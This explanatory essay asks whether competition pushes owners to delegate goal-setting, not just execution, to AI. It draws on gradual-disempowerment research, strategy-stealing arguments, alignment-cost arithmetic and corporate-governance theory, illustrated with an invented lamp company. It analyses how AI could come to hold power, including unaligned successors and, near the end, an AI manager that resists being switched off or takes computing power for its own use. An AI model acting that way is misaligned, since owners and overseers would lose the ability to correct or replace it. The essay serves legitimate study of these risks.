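# Does competition force people to hand goal-setting to AI, or only execution?

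## The question and the levels of decision it concerns

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in many small steps. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) as a contrast to the more familiar scenario in which a hostile AI system suddenly seizes power. In their account, companies, governments and individuals hand over work and decisions because they benefit from doing so, and together these choices leave people unable to steer the institutions they live under.

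Competition drives much of the delegation to AI. A company that doesn't delegate falls behind one that does, so refusing stops being a real option. It is less clear how much a company must delegate. It might hand over its purchasing, bookkeeping and software while its owners still decide what the firm is for, or it might have to hand over that decision too. People could steer an economy in which they do little of the labour if companies only had to delegate the work, but not if companies also had to delegate the choice of goals.

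### The argument from competition

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why today's economy serves people tolerably well. People deliberately steer it by buying, boycotting and striking. It also depends on their work and spending, so it has to give them something in return. Pay for labour has made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Once AI does the work more cheaply, that dependence fades, along with most of the reason to produce what people want.

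Several incentives push firms in this direction. Developers can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers of people pay social security contributions and follow minimum-wage and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect machines to replace, which hastens the replacement. These incentives encourage firms to replace workers, but competitive pressure is the one that pushes them to hand over decisions.

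Once AI systems read market trends better than managers and make better, faster decisions about investments, supply chains and resource allocation, a company that keeps strict human oversight of those decisions makes them more slowly or less well. That is a significant disadvantage, perhaps large enough to put it out of business. The firms that remain are the ones that ceded substantial control to AI.

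Kulveit and colleagues offer this as a forecast. They do not estimate the size of the disadvantage or compare firms that kept oversight with firms that dropped it. They also do not specify which decisions "strict human oversight" covers. An owner who checks every invoice and an owner who sets the company's aims once a year both exercise oversight, but the first does far more work. The highest-level decisions Kulveit and colleagues list are investment and resource allocation, yet they warn that humanity would lose the ability to direct economic resources toward its chosen ends. Even if they are right about investment and supply chains, they would still need to explain how losing control of those decisions leads to losing that ability.

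### Five levels in one company

Take an invented company, Corrie Lamps, which makes bicycle lamps, employs 200 people and belongs to two sisters.

The top level consists of *final ends*, the things people want for their own sake. The sisters want a secure income for their families, and they want the town where they grew up to have decent jobs. The company is a means to both, so they give it an *objective*, or stated target, of making £2 million in profit a year while keeping the factory in the town. *Goal-setting* means choosing and revising final ends and objectives.

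*Strategy*, the level below the objective, is the choice of markets, products or positions to pursue. Corrie sells sturdy lamps to commuters through bicycle shops and leaves racing cyclists and supermarkets to its rivals. *Resource allocation* divides money, staff, computing power and capacity among activities. Half of Corrie's £3 million budget this year goes to a new rechargeable lamp, a third to advertising and the rest to a machine for the assembly line. *Execution* is all the work of carrying out the plan, including designing the circuit, buying the diodes, writing the advertisements and replying to a customer whose lamp leaked.

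AI could take over these levels from the bottom up. When it takes over execution, the sisters mostly notice lower costs. When it takes over allocation, it shifts money between the new lamp and advertising every week, depending on which earns more. When it takes over strategy, it finds that cheap lamps for supermarkets bring in more than sturdy ones for commuters, and changes the range. Then it reports that a rival with a cheaper site abroad is undercutting Corrie, and it drops the condition about the town. In the last stage, the company grows and buys other companies, and what the sisters want no longer affects any decision. The decisions that Kulveit and colleagues name belong to the lower levels. Supply chains are part of execution, budgets are part of allocation, and a large investment such as a new plant is already partly strategy.

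### Where a goal ends and its execution begins

The five levels are less distinct than they look. The political scientist and economist Herbert Simon explains why in *Administrative Behavior* (Simon, 1997; first published in 1947). He describes a walker who contracts his leg muscles to take a step, takes the step to reach a mail box, goes to the mail box to post a letter, and posts the letter to tell somebody something. Simonsen (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*, a lecture note on the book, quotes the general rule that each level is an end relative to the levels below it and a means to the levels above it.

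At Corrie, the £2 million profit is a means for the sisters but the managing director's goal. The director aims to reach it by winning commuters, which is the head of product's goal. In the boardroom, a lamp that weighs under 100 grams is a detail of execution, but it is the engineer's goal for the whole year.

The sentence "people set the goals and AI executes" can describe very different companies. In one, somebody tells the system to order 40,000 diodes at under 12 pence each. In another, the sisters tell it to keep their families secure and the town in work. The AI executes in both, but in the second it also picks the profit target, the market and the budget. Anyone who claims that competition forces people to give up only execution has to specify which of these decisions people still make.

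Simon called decisions that select final goals value judgments, and decisions that implement them factual judgments. He warned that the problems administrators face mix the two. For example, a police department aims to catch criminals partly as an end in itself and partly to protect citizens. This mixing complicates any plan to leave the value judgments to people and give the factual ones to machines. Simon also listed faults in the means-and-ends picture, which Simonsen quotes: it hides the comparison between alternatives, fails to separate value from fact, and neglects time. The five levels have the same faults, and they divide a continuous chain of means and ends at convenient points.

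Delegating the lower levels of decision can also delegate part of the goal-setting. Simon observes that a recreation department may want to improve children's health, occupy their leisure and prevent delinquency without ever deciding how much each aim counts. Its actual programme then determines the weights. If most of the effort goes into athletics for adolescent boys, that activity has a heavy weight in practice, whether or not anybody intended it. The sisters, likewise, have never said how much profit they would give up to keep a job in the town. Whoever divides the £3 million between a machine that replaces twelve workers and a lamp that needs all twelve makes that decision for them. An AI system confined to resource allocation would therefore set part of the objective, unless the sisters' instructions specified how to weigh profit against jobs.

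### When people hold a level

Handing over a task is different from losing control of the goal it serves. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and revise them as things change. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinates whose goals fit the higher ones. Chin and colleagues add that one should always ask who is in control and at what level, because losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one.

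People hold one of the five levels if they can decide what happens there, tell whether that decision is being followed, and change it.

- **Setting.** The sisters pass for the objective if they chose the £2 million and the condition about the town for reasons of their own and could have chosen otherwise. They fail if the figure arrives from the system and they have no grounds for preferring another.
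- **Telling.** A payroll list and a walk through the factory gate show whether the jobs are still in the town. Whether Corrie still favours commuters is harder to see. The answer lies in thousands of prices and advertising purchases, which the sisters may know only from a summary that the same AI system wrote.
- **Changing.** If they raise the target or drop it, the company has to follow within a reasonable time and at a cost it can survive. It cannot if nobody remains who could run the assembly line without the system.

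Passing is a matter of degree, and the results can differ from level to level. The sisters may firmly control the objective without knowing how the AI buys diodes, and signing every purchase order does not guarantee them any control over it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not establish that a society is disempowered, since people may retain effective decision rights, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

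The tests also show a gap between *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide, and *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. A company's articles of association show who may set its objective, but not whether that person could tell if the company had abandoned it.

### Three positions

The most reassuring view is that competition forces people to hand over execution but not goal-setting. Customers choose a lamp for its quality and price, regardless of who set the manufacturer's profit target. Owners could set goals and limits and let AI decide how to meet them, as managers do with trusted staff. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) likens AI to management by objectives, in which employees receive goals, constraints and a required quality, then decide how to do the whole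 task. One stage in a table of business models in *AI is the Strategy* (2025) has AI leading operations while people define objectives and step in selectively. Shareholders similarly already direct companies they do not run. Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy an unaligned AI could use, also supports this view. If the view is right, the conclusion of the economic argument for disempowerment does not follow from its premise, because firms would shed human workers and managers but the economy would still pursue goals that some people chose. The view depends on *intent alignment*, meaning that AI systems try to do what the person they work for wants.

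Others expect owners to hand goal-setting to AI along with the work. Goals need revising when a rival launches a product or a tariff arrives, and owners who meet once a quarter revise them slowly. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe this pressure inside firms that develop AI in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. Once AI agents do most of the research, the steps that people still do become bottlenecks, and each further handover speeds up the work more than the last. They expect decisions about research direction to follow, although they report that people still set the higher-level direction today. For companies in general, *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) raises the possibility that owners could delegate even big-picture monitoring to machines. If owners do hand over goal-setting, the disempowerment argument holds almost as written, and obedient AI is no remedy. Any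 owner who insists on choosing the goals loses market share, so only a rule that binds all the rivals could protect the choice. This position is weakest for final ends. A machine might well set a better profit target than the sisters do, but it is hard to say what a better answer to what they want from life would be, or why a customer would reward it. A defender can reply that competition can defeat the sisters' wishes without replacing them, because a company that spends money on those wishes falls behind its rivals. That reply raises the separate question of whether competition already dictates what owners can aim for.

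People may also keep setting goals in name while their choices decide nothing. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state in which people are nominally sovereign and still vote, and politicians appear to decide, but neither has much influence on high-level decisions. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes how the same thing could happen inside an organisation. AI sorts the incoming cases, generates the candidate actions and summarises long material. Once its proposals arrive ready-made with a plausible justification, decision support turns into "delegated judgement". At Corrie, the sisters would receive three strategies each January, with one marked as recommended, and would approve it. They would formally pass the setting test but fail the other two. People could then lose power without any visible transfer of authority, and a law requiring a human signature on major decisions would not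 prevent it. Pistillo and colleagues see a similar danger in AI research, where people may lose track of which goals AI agents are pursuing once the agents set the priorities. This argument is easy to overstate, because people have always relied on advisers, and an owner who can commission a second opinion, or who notices that the town has lost its factory, has more than formal control.

### Loss by everyone and concentration in a few

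Much of the debate about AI and the economy concerns a different danger, that a small group of people will end up with most of the power. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this danger and add that AI systems could gain a great deal of power at the expense of humans in general.

Suppose AI does the work of all 200 employees at Corrie and the sisters still set the company's goals. The employees lose their wages and their ability to strike, while the sisters lose nothing and may gain. This is concentration of power, and it is consistent with the view that competition forces people to hand over only execution. Suppose instead that the sisters collect their dividends but can no longer tell what the company is doing or change its course. Then the owners have lost control too, however rich they are. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder form of this, which they call "relative disempowerment",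 in which people keep substantial wealth through capital ownership, redistribution or a basic income, but play a shrinking part in economic decisions.

The remedies differ too. Higher taxes on profits, wider share ownership and stronger voting rights work against concentrated power because they make the people who hold it share it with others. If nobody sets companies' goals any longer, wider share ownership spreads the income but does not change the companies' direction. Concentrated power may also be hard to undo, since Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government with AI-run police and armies would no longer need human soldiers, who can refuse orders.

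Whether a world directed by fifty owners counts as permanent disempowerment is partly a matter of definition. Sienicki and Sienicki define the term as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and of any realistic means of restoring it. The fifty would still have influence, but most other people would have lost theirs. If rivalry between firms does push goal-setting out of human hands, the owners lose it too, and a world of concentrated power could become one in which no person holds any.

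## Why keeping the goals might cost almost nothing

Competition can force people to give up goal-setting only if keeping it makes a company weaker. An owner who states once what she wants and then doesn't interfere may hardly slow her company at all. Several people who work on AI alignment think people could go on choosing the goals of an economy in which they do no work, because an owner needs to give the machine very little information to convey her goals.

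### A short instruction

Suppose AI does everything at Corrie Lamps, including strategy. The sisters need only a few sentences to tell it what they want for their families and the town, and those may hold for years, because what people want from life changes more slowly than diode prices. Pricing, buying and product design call for thousands of decisions a day, but the AI makes all of them, so the company never has to wait for the sisters.

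The sisters don't even need to know yet what they want. Almost any final goal is easier to reach with more money, land, computing power or political weight. These resources are *flexible influence*, because their holder can later put them to nearly any use. So the sisters can tell their AI to gain resources and keep the sisters in charge of them, and choose their final goals later. A rival owner who cares only about growth tells his AI just to gain resources. The two systems should enter the same markets, borrow on the same terms and cut the same costs until the sisters spend their fortune on the town and the rival buys another factory.

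On this view, the cost of keeping control is the extra expense of having the AI follow the instruction "keep us in charge." This expense is small if the AI is intent-aligned and understands what being in charge means without asking every hour, and if the sisters' claim on the company remains secure while they aren't watching.

The sisters' current goal costs more than this, because its condition about the town rules out cheaper sites. They could drop that condition, get richer and rebuild the town later. But a town that loses its factory for twenty years loses its young people, and money made later can't give them the jobs they needed at the time. The argument works best for goals that an owner can postpone.

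### Capital that no longer needs people

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out much of the economics in an early essay on machine intelligence and capital. He began with a deliberately crude model in which next year's resources come mostly from this year's, and whoever controls resources now controls what those resources produce. Christiano tracked values rather than people, so a value "controls" a machine if someone uses the machine to serve that value. If everyone reinvested everything, each value's share of resources would stay constant, and a value that gained 1% of the world's resources would keep about 1% for a very long time. If some people spend part of their resources, their values lose share to those of people who save, until the savers' values control nearly everything and the shares stop changing.

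The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had a small and unpredictable effect on today's world. Christiano's main explanation is that people are the most important resource, and nobody can really control the next generation. A mill owner can leave his mill to his son but can't decide what his workers' children will do.

Machine intelligence could close that gap. Once it pushes wages below what a person needs to live on, wealth consists of machines, land, natural resources and ideas, and an owner can hold all of these along with what they produce. Christiano wrote that people then matter only as actors who make decisions, and no longer as workers or even as managers whose decisions are economically useful. This is the purest form of the view that competition forces people to hand over only execution, because the owner does no useful work and still chooses the goals. He called this outcome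 plausible but far from certain, and he worried that the same transition could shift much of the world's influence to machines with alien values.

### Copying whatever the rival does

The crude model assumes that all owners invest equally well. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) states what this requires when some competitors are AI systems that serve nobody. For any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size must have an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence.

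The name comes from game theory. In a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, such as noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself, so both players would be guaranteed to win, which is impossible.

Christiano applied a related argument by Jessica Taylor about games in which the players' shares always add up to one. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people with aligned AI control 99%. If the people form 99 groups, each with as much as the unaligned AI and able to do whatever it can, then by symmetry all hundred players expect the same share, and people end up with 99% of the influence. Taylor's proofs are narrower than this intuition, since one theorem covers a very particular kind of game and another requires a coalition of a certain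 size that knows the other players' strategies in advance.

Christiano treated the assumption as a premise for other arguments rather than an established fact, and he listed eleven ways it could fail. Several of them concern goals that are easier to pursue than others. An AI is easier to train, and an institution easier to build, when people can check whether its goal has been achieved. Groups also coordinate more easily around a simple goal. Profit is much easier to check than whether the sisters are still in charge of the company, so a system trained on both parts of their instruction may learn the profit part better.

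The assumption can also fail because the real world is not a fixed prize to divide. A group can gain by threatening to destroy things, or it can leave the work of reducing extinction risk to larger groups and still get the same benefit. People also want things besides influence, such as staying alive and staying in touch with the world without losing their minds. An engineered pandemic would threaten people's survival but not software's. Some readers of the essay concluded that the assumption has too many exceptions to be useful. That seems too strong for two lamp companies that both answer to human owners, since neither is likely to start a pandemic, but they too have goals that are hard to check.

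### Deciding what to want while the machines compete

If an AI can gather resources before its owner has decided what to use them for, she can take her time deciding. Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition* bases a proposal on this idea. He uses "competition" for making money, fighting wars and running political campaigns, and "deliberation" for working out what we want, learning about the world and settling disagreements. Competing changes people and pushes them to delegate to whichever AI is available first, even though on reflection they would delegate only to an AI whose judgement they trusted more than their own.

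Rivals could agree to pause competition until they have worked out what they want, but they would have to halt war and any economic development that gave one of them a later advantage. Christiano preferred to let the competition continue and keep its results from affecting their deliberation. In his example, two rivals, Alice and Bob, each hand their business and defence to an AI system that also keeps them safe. By then, their own efforts would add so little that they can stop competing themselves. When they know what they want, they tell their AIs how to use what they have won.

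Christiano didn't expect a complete separation. Alice and Bob learn from each other by talking, but each also gains by manipulating the other, so both have a reason to become cleverer faster and perhaps to rely on an AI they shouldn't trust. Timing is also a problem. While neither knows who will come out ahead, both would gladly promise to treat each other decently. But one owner can state a goal in a sentence, while two people who disagree have to talk it through, which is slow. If their machines compete at full speed in the meantime, Alice or Bob may become vastly stronger before they reach an agreement, and they will have lost the chance for a fair bargain.

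Competition also helps correct mistaken thinking. Somebody with a badly mistaken picture of the world tends to lose money, and a machine that shields her from competition lets her keep her money without correcting the mistake. Christiano found this frightening, though on balance he still favoured separating deliberation from competition. A discussion below *Decoupling deliberation from competition* set out two versions of the worry. In the hopeful version, only a few people would go wrong, and competition usefully weeds them out. In the gloomy version, nearly everyone would go wrong, and only continual selection keeps progress going. Christiano saw little empirical support for widespread, permanent backsliding. If the gloomy version is right, a machine that keeps its owners in charge could work perfectly and still do them serious harm that no measure of market share would detect.

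### An owner who never checks

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, applied similar reasoning to Kulveit and colleagues' argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepted that people will stop earning wages, but he couldn't find a reason why AI systems would come to own capital. If they own none, all income goes to people as capital income, though perhaps to very few of them.

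Davidson argued that competition doesn't change this, because he could let his AIs make him as much money as possible "with 0 oversight or need to check in with me". The case for disempowerment relies most on human oversight being a competitive handicap. In Davidson's scenario, the owner avoids that handicap by giving up oversight but keeping the shares, and so moves as fast as anyone. He also described a worst case in which the most powerful people stay in a bunker during ferocious competition, then come out and take control of what their AI delegates have won.

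An owner like this chose the goal and can perhaps still change it, but she can't tell whether the company is following it, so she relies on the AI being aligned. Davidson was open about this, and thought the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a few people.

Jan Kulveit, replying under the post, doubted that formal ownership would keep giving owners real control. His example was the British tax authority, which descends from a chain of bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. Kings once had considerable say in what these bodies collected and could spend the proceeds. The authority still collects in His Majesty's name, but he now has very little say. Another commenter answered that kings were forced to give up their revenue. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs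 gave up power with those examples in mind. The history doesn't support either side well, because in Britain an organised rival took power from the king, while an owner who never checks her company may have no visible rival. She could also lose the company gradually, as its money goes to whoever runs it.

### Two teams

David Krueger, who wrote the disempowerment paper with Kulveit and colleagues, thinks that telling an AI to keep people in charge puts a team at a disadvantage. In a 2025 exchange about the paper with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, he proposed a simple model. Two teams of people and AI compete, and people are in charge of both at the start. One team asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The other asks for the same, on condition that its people are sure to stay in charge. Whichever team has more power when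 the week ends survives. Krueger predicted that the unconstrained team would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power.

This argument is nearly impossible to refute mathematically, because adding a constraint to a maximisation problem can never raise the maximum. But the constraint may lower it only slightly, and the model doesn't determine by how much. The word "sure" matters here, because making an outcome certain usually requires giving up far more than making it likely.

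Greenblatt asked why only one team could survive, and whether the constrained team's loss would recur or happen once. He also changed the set-up so that the team's people want to maximize their expected power and no longer demand certainty. In his version, two AI companies compete while governments do nothing. One company only wants AI systems descended from its own to hold power, and the other wants its people to control as many resources as possible. By luck, the human-led company starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every value equally likely.

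If alignment is solved, the human-led company's AI can seek power exactly as its rival's AI does. It lets the company's people decide how its resources are eventually used, and uses a tiny fraction of them to keep those people alive. Greenblatt put the human-led company's chance of winning at almost 1/2, even if the winner takes everything.

If alignment isn't solved, the human-led company has to spend time on it. Greenblatt supposed that a month of extra delay gives this safety work a 50% chance of success. The company then wins the race only if luck would otherwise have put it more than a month ahead. Leads that large make up two of the six months in the range, so the chance of winning is 1/3. Multiplying by the 1/2 chance that the safety work succeeds gives 1/6, a third of the company's original chance.

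These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on them. If a month's work always succeeded, the company would keep a chance of 1/3. A two-month delay would leave 1/6, even if the work never failed. If head starts ranged over a year in either direction, the original one-month delay with even odds of success would leave 11/48, or about 23%, and nearly all of the drop from 50% would come from the risk that alignment fails rather than from the delay.

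Greenblatt didn't think this loss was an example of gradual disempowerment, because one company had failed to align its AI and the people at the other didn't care about staying in control. Where people do care, he thought self-interest would be enough to keep them in control, since shareholders and board members want to keep their power and will vote accordingly, without any grand agreement. Krueger instead expected decision-makers who care about immediate political survival, and who feel powerful while they hand over more and more control, to displace those who worry about where it leads.

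Another participant compared two rival companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One employs a person at $5,000 and five AI workers at $1,000 each, and the other runs ten AI workers. An investor will back the second. This is a good argument that people lose their jobs, but it doesn't apply to the owners. The sisters don't work on Corrie's assembly line, and the investor still decides where the money goes.

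### Paying once or paying for ever

Greenblatt thought he and Krueger disagreed because he expected a one-time cost to help people keep setting the goals, while he took Krueger to expect a permanent cost. Growth makes the difference between the two very large.

Suppose two groups start with equal resources that grow at a continuous rate *g* of 30% a year, and one group gives up a fraction *c* of its growth rate to keep people in charge. After *t* years, that group has e^(−*cgt*) times as much as its rival. If it gives up 1% of its growth rate, it has 86% as much as its rival after 50 years. If it gives up 10%, it has 22% as much. If it instead loses 10% of its resources once and then grows as fast as its rival, it stays at 90%.

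| Cost of keeping control | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the growth rate, continually | 97% | 86% | 74% |
| 10% of the growth rate, continually | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 10% of resources, once | 90% | 90% | 90% |

How far a group falls behind depends on how much the economy has grown, not on how many years have passed. At a continuous growth rate of 100% a year, a group that gives up a tenth of its growth is, after 15 years, 22% of the size it would otherwise have been.

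A cost can also recur without compounding. Greenblatt noted that feeding everyone takes around 1% of world output today. Suppose a group sets aside a fixed sum each year, equal to 1% of its first year's income, and reinvests the rest. As its income grows, the sum becomes a smaller share of it, and the group ends up with 99% of the income of a rival that sets aside nothing. In general, a group that spends a fixed share *k* of its first year's income every year ends up with 1 − *k* of the rival's income. One critic objected that people want to live as comfortably as they do now, which takes close to all of today's output. If *k* reaches 100%, the group has nothing left to reinvest and never grows. The loss is smaller if the contest begins later. Once the economy has grown tenfold, the same comfort takes a tenth of income, and the group ends up at 90%.

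Falling behind a rival doesn't always mean losing. On these invented growth rates, the group at 22% still has more than 700,000 times what it started with. If the sisters only want secure incomes and work for the town, that is plenty. But in a war, a bidding contest or a price war, the 22% is what matters.

These arguments don't settle whether the real cost is continual, and nobody in the exchange had measured it. Davidson, arguing against his own position, conceded in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that there "might be ongoing alignment taxes", because aligning AI may get harder as systems become more intelligent and their work more complex. He also gave a reason to expect the cost to fall. Systems aligned well enough to do useful alignment research would help build better-aligned successors, which would do better research in turn. Greenblatt relied on a similar process, in which AI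 systems, once they are good enough, actively try to keep people in power.

### Obeying an owner who is wrong

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI alignment, raised a different problem in the comments on the strategy-stealing essay. He saw a fundamental tension between an AI's deference to its user and long-term success. People make many mistakes about how to get what they want. An AI that defers to its user will respect those mistakes, and a rival AI that defers to nobody will exploit them. It is also unclear how a user can copy a strategy that is too subtle for her to understand.

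Christiano replied that he had in mind an instruction like "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control", meaning control of the company and its profits. He never meant the AI deferring to an instruction to start a car company because cars are said to be profitable. The owner's mistakes about the car market do no harm, because she never gives an opinion on it.

Wei Dai wasn't satisfied, because Christiano had earlier described AI that serves much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday or fixing a bug without adding new ones. Wei Dai suspected him of using the narrow sense to argue that the AI is safe and the broad sense to argue that it can compete. Christiano answered that the narrow versions described a step in training, and that the AI people finally use would learn from a still smarter system, which would value resources using everything an unaligned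 AI knows. He added that he was referring to what users would prefer on reflection, because they may be unable to tell whether they are in control.

That reply shows how the sisters can stay competitive, but they have to rely on the AI to interpret their instruction. The instruction can be short only because the AI already understands enough to supply most of its meaning. The AI has to work out what the sisters would count as being in charge if they thought about it carefully, and they can't easily check its answer. A rival's AI that is told only to gain resources has less to get wrong.

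Christiano conceded that people sometimes give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. He also accepted that people who care less about the long term may give unaligned systems an advantage, though he expected this to be a one-time loss. Wei Dai thought that even a one-time loss could eliminate much of the future's potential value.

### The price of proof

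An AI can be aligned without anybody knowing it. Krueger expected high-quality assurance, meaning good evidence that a system does what its owners want, to stay extremely costly even if alignment itself is solved. He argued that trusting the system without that evidence would be irresponsible, and that the people who trust it anyway will ship first and win.

He imagined an aligned AI honestly offering to build its owners a successor that has only a 90% chance of being aligned, but that will win the competition for them if it is. He thought people would say yes. If they accept ten such offers and the risks are independent, the chance that all ten successors are aligned is 0.9^10, or about 35%, even though the AI obeyed its owners faithfully each time it made the offer.

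Greenblatt considered a similar risk, that AI systems in a hurry might fail to align their successors, and still counted it as a one-time loss. The arithmetic supports him if the risk shrinks quickly. If the chance of failure is 10% for the first successor and halves with each one after that, the chance that every successor is aligned levels off at about 81%, however many there are. Whether the risk shrinks like this depends on whether each generation makes the next one easier or harder to verify, and the research on that is unfinished.

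### When only one competitor survives

A small handicap matters much less when chance affects the outcome. Krueger's contest leaves one survivor, so if the two teams start exactly equal and nothing happens by chance, the team with the slightly more burdensome instruction always loses. In Greenblatt's race, where head starts range from minus three to plus three months, a one-day handicap lowers the human-led company's chance of winning from 50% to about 49.4%.

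Having more rivals has the opposite effect. Suppose luck puts each company at a random point within a six-month range, and the company furthest ahead takes everything. Against one rival, a company that gives up a month for safety wins about 35% of the time instead of 50%. Against nine rivals that give up nothing, it wins 1.6% of the time instead of 10%, because at least one of them is almost always near the front. A one-time delay that does little damage against one rival can therefore nearly eliminate a company's chance of winning against many. In most markets, though, the leader doesn't take everything. Corrie could lose a fifth of its sales to a bolder rival and go on making lamps for the customers it kept.

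Owners could also fail together, even if each had an obedient AI. The disempowerment paper claims that even fully aligned personal AI representatives won't necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour, and one of its writers confirmed this in the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. In these problems, everyone would gain if all held back, but each gains by pressing on. Greenblatt granted that, in principle, people who all seek power could harm one another until some non-human entity holds nearly everything, but he saw no plausible case for it and didn't think the paper had made one. If it did happen, the sisters would still be free to choose any goal but would have almost nothing left to pursue it with.

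## How shareholders and boards direct companies they do not run

People who expect owners to keep choosing the goals while AI does the work often cite shareholders as an example. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds shares in two thousand companies has never met their managers and doesn't know what most of the companies make, yet the managers generally try to earn money for her. Economists and lawyers have studied why for almost a century, and their explanation relies on conditions that an AI manager might not meet.

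### Ownership without control

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means sorted the 200 largest American companies outside finance by who controlled them. In 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth, nobody owned enough shares to dominate the managers. The managers ran the shareholder votes and in effect picked their own successors.

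In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling worked out what it costs when a manager owns only part of the company. If the managing director of Corrie Lamps owned all of it, spending £100,000 of its money on a car she didn't need would cost her £100,000. If she owned only 5% of the shares, it would cost her £5,000 and the other shareholders £95,000, so she would buy the car if it was worth more than £5,000 to her.

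*Agency cost* is what owners lose because the agent acting for them has other interests or better information. Jensen and Meckling divided it into what the owners spend on monitoring, what the manager spends on reassuring them, and the loss that remains. Even a well-run company has some remaining loss, because at some point another pound spent on monitoring saves less than a pound.

An AI manager has no use for a car, and an intent-aligned one wouldn't divert money to anything else its owners don't want. The owners would still have to pay to find out whether it was aligned. This is a monitoring cost, and David Krueger expects such assurance to stay expensive. An AI could also have expensive wants of its own. Carlier and Davidson suggest in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* that an AI might take its reward in extra computing power, which it could use for its own purposes.

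### Who proposes and who approves

In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen split a decision into four steps: proposing a course of action, approving it, carrying it out, and checking the result and rewarding or punishing those responsible. In a large company, managers propose and carry out decisions, and the board approves them and checks the results. Shareholders vote on only a few matters, such as electing directors and approving mergers.

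At Corrie, the AI might propose a £1 million production line for supermarket lamps. The board would approve it, the AI would build it, and a year later the board would review the sales. This would take the directors a few hours and give them a say over strategy and large investments without involving them in execution. None of these four steps involves choosing the objective. Fama and Jensen assumed that shareholders want their shares to be worth as much as possible.

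Fama and Jensen explain this split as a result of competition. Organisations survive if they deliver what customers want at the lowest price that covers their costs. Managers who own few shares don't bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, and a company that lets them approve their own proposals loses too much to them, so the companies that survive are those that separate proposing from approving. Fama and Jensen supported this with descriptions of how companies, charities and professional partnerships organise themselves, not with measurements, but it is still a serious difficulty for the view that competition always strips away oversight. Among human managers, competition seems to have favoured companies with an approval step, even though it slows them down.

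Board approval is worth the delay because managers may be disloyal or mistaken. If an AI manager were reliably loyal and correct, asking the board would only slow the company down, and competition would favour companies that stopped asking. The pressure to drop human approval therefore depends partly on how far owners can trust the AI, and a company that drops it too early can lose to a more careful rival.

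Boards also need people to keep them informed. Fama and Jensen expected senior managers on the board to bring knowledge of the company, junior managers to watch their superiors, and outside directors to protect their own reputations as good judges. Corrie would lose the first two if AI did all the work, since no employee would be left to tell a director that the sales figures looked odd. Several AI systems could watch one another if they were different enough not to share the same faults. The same condition would apply if AI systems sat on the board, one of the roles Rhee (2025) imagines for them in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*

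### What lets owners look away

Shareholders who would disagree about almost everything else can agree that they want their shares to be worth more, because each of them can spend the money as she pleases. This shared objective means they don't have to discuss what the company is for, and it works just as well when AI earns the profit. But shareholders usually leave out objectives like the sisters' condition about the town, and most of the other supports also work best when the objective is profit.

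People who study a company trade its shares based on what they learn, so the share price lets an owner who knows nothing about the company use their knowledge. Corrie has no share price. The economist Philip Trammell reports in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. Researchers mostly attribute the rise to technology and other intangible assets, which outsiders find hard to value. Trammell expects intangibles to become more important, so market prices may cover less of the economy just as companies become harder to understand from the inside.

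Audited accounts help because the auditor doesn't answer to the manager alone. AI could strengthen audits by examining every transaction instead of the sample a human auditor would take. But if the company, its auditor and the investors who use AI to help them vote all rely on copies of one model, the copies will probably miss the same mistakes.

Owners can also dismiss the manager. Companies seldom admit to sacking a chief executive, so *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2021) ignores the official reasons for leaving and estimates how many departures wouldn't have happened if the company had performed well. It puts the figure at between 38% and 55% of all departures, more than earlier studies had counted as forced. It also finds that boards seem to learn slowly whether a chief executive is any good. *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) fits a model to data on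 firings and profits and finds that boards behave as if replacing a chief executive cost shareholders at least $200 million. Most of that apparent cost reflects executives' entrenchment. The model predicts that shareholder value would rise by 3% if this cost were removed.

Owners can fire a bad manager, and the threat of being fired deters other managers from performing badly. An AI system may not mind being switched off, in which case the threat has no effect. If it does mind, it has a reason to resist. Replacing an AI manager could be easier than replacing a person, because a new system can start work the next day, unless the old one holds everything the company knows about its suppliers and customers. Because there are only a few AI developers to choose from, the replacement might also be nearly identical to the old manager. Rhee (2026) proposes in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* that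 owners of AI-managed firms keep the power to remove the AI, approve certain matters themselves, and write duties of loyalty into its contract.

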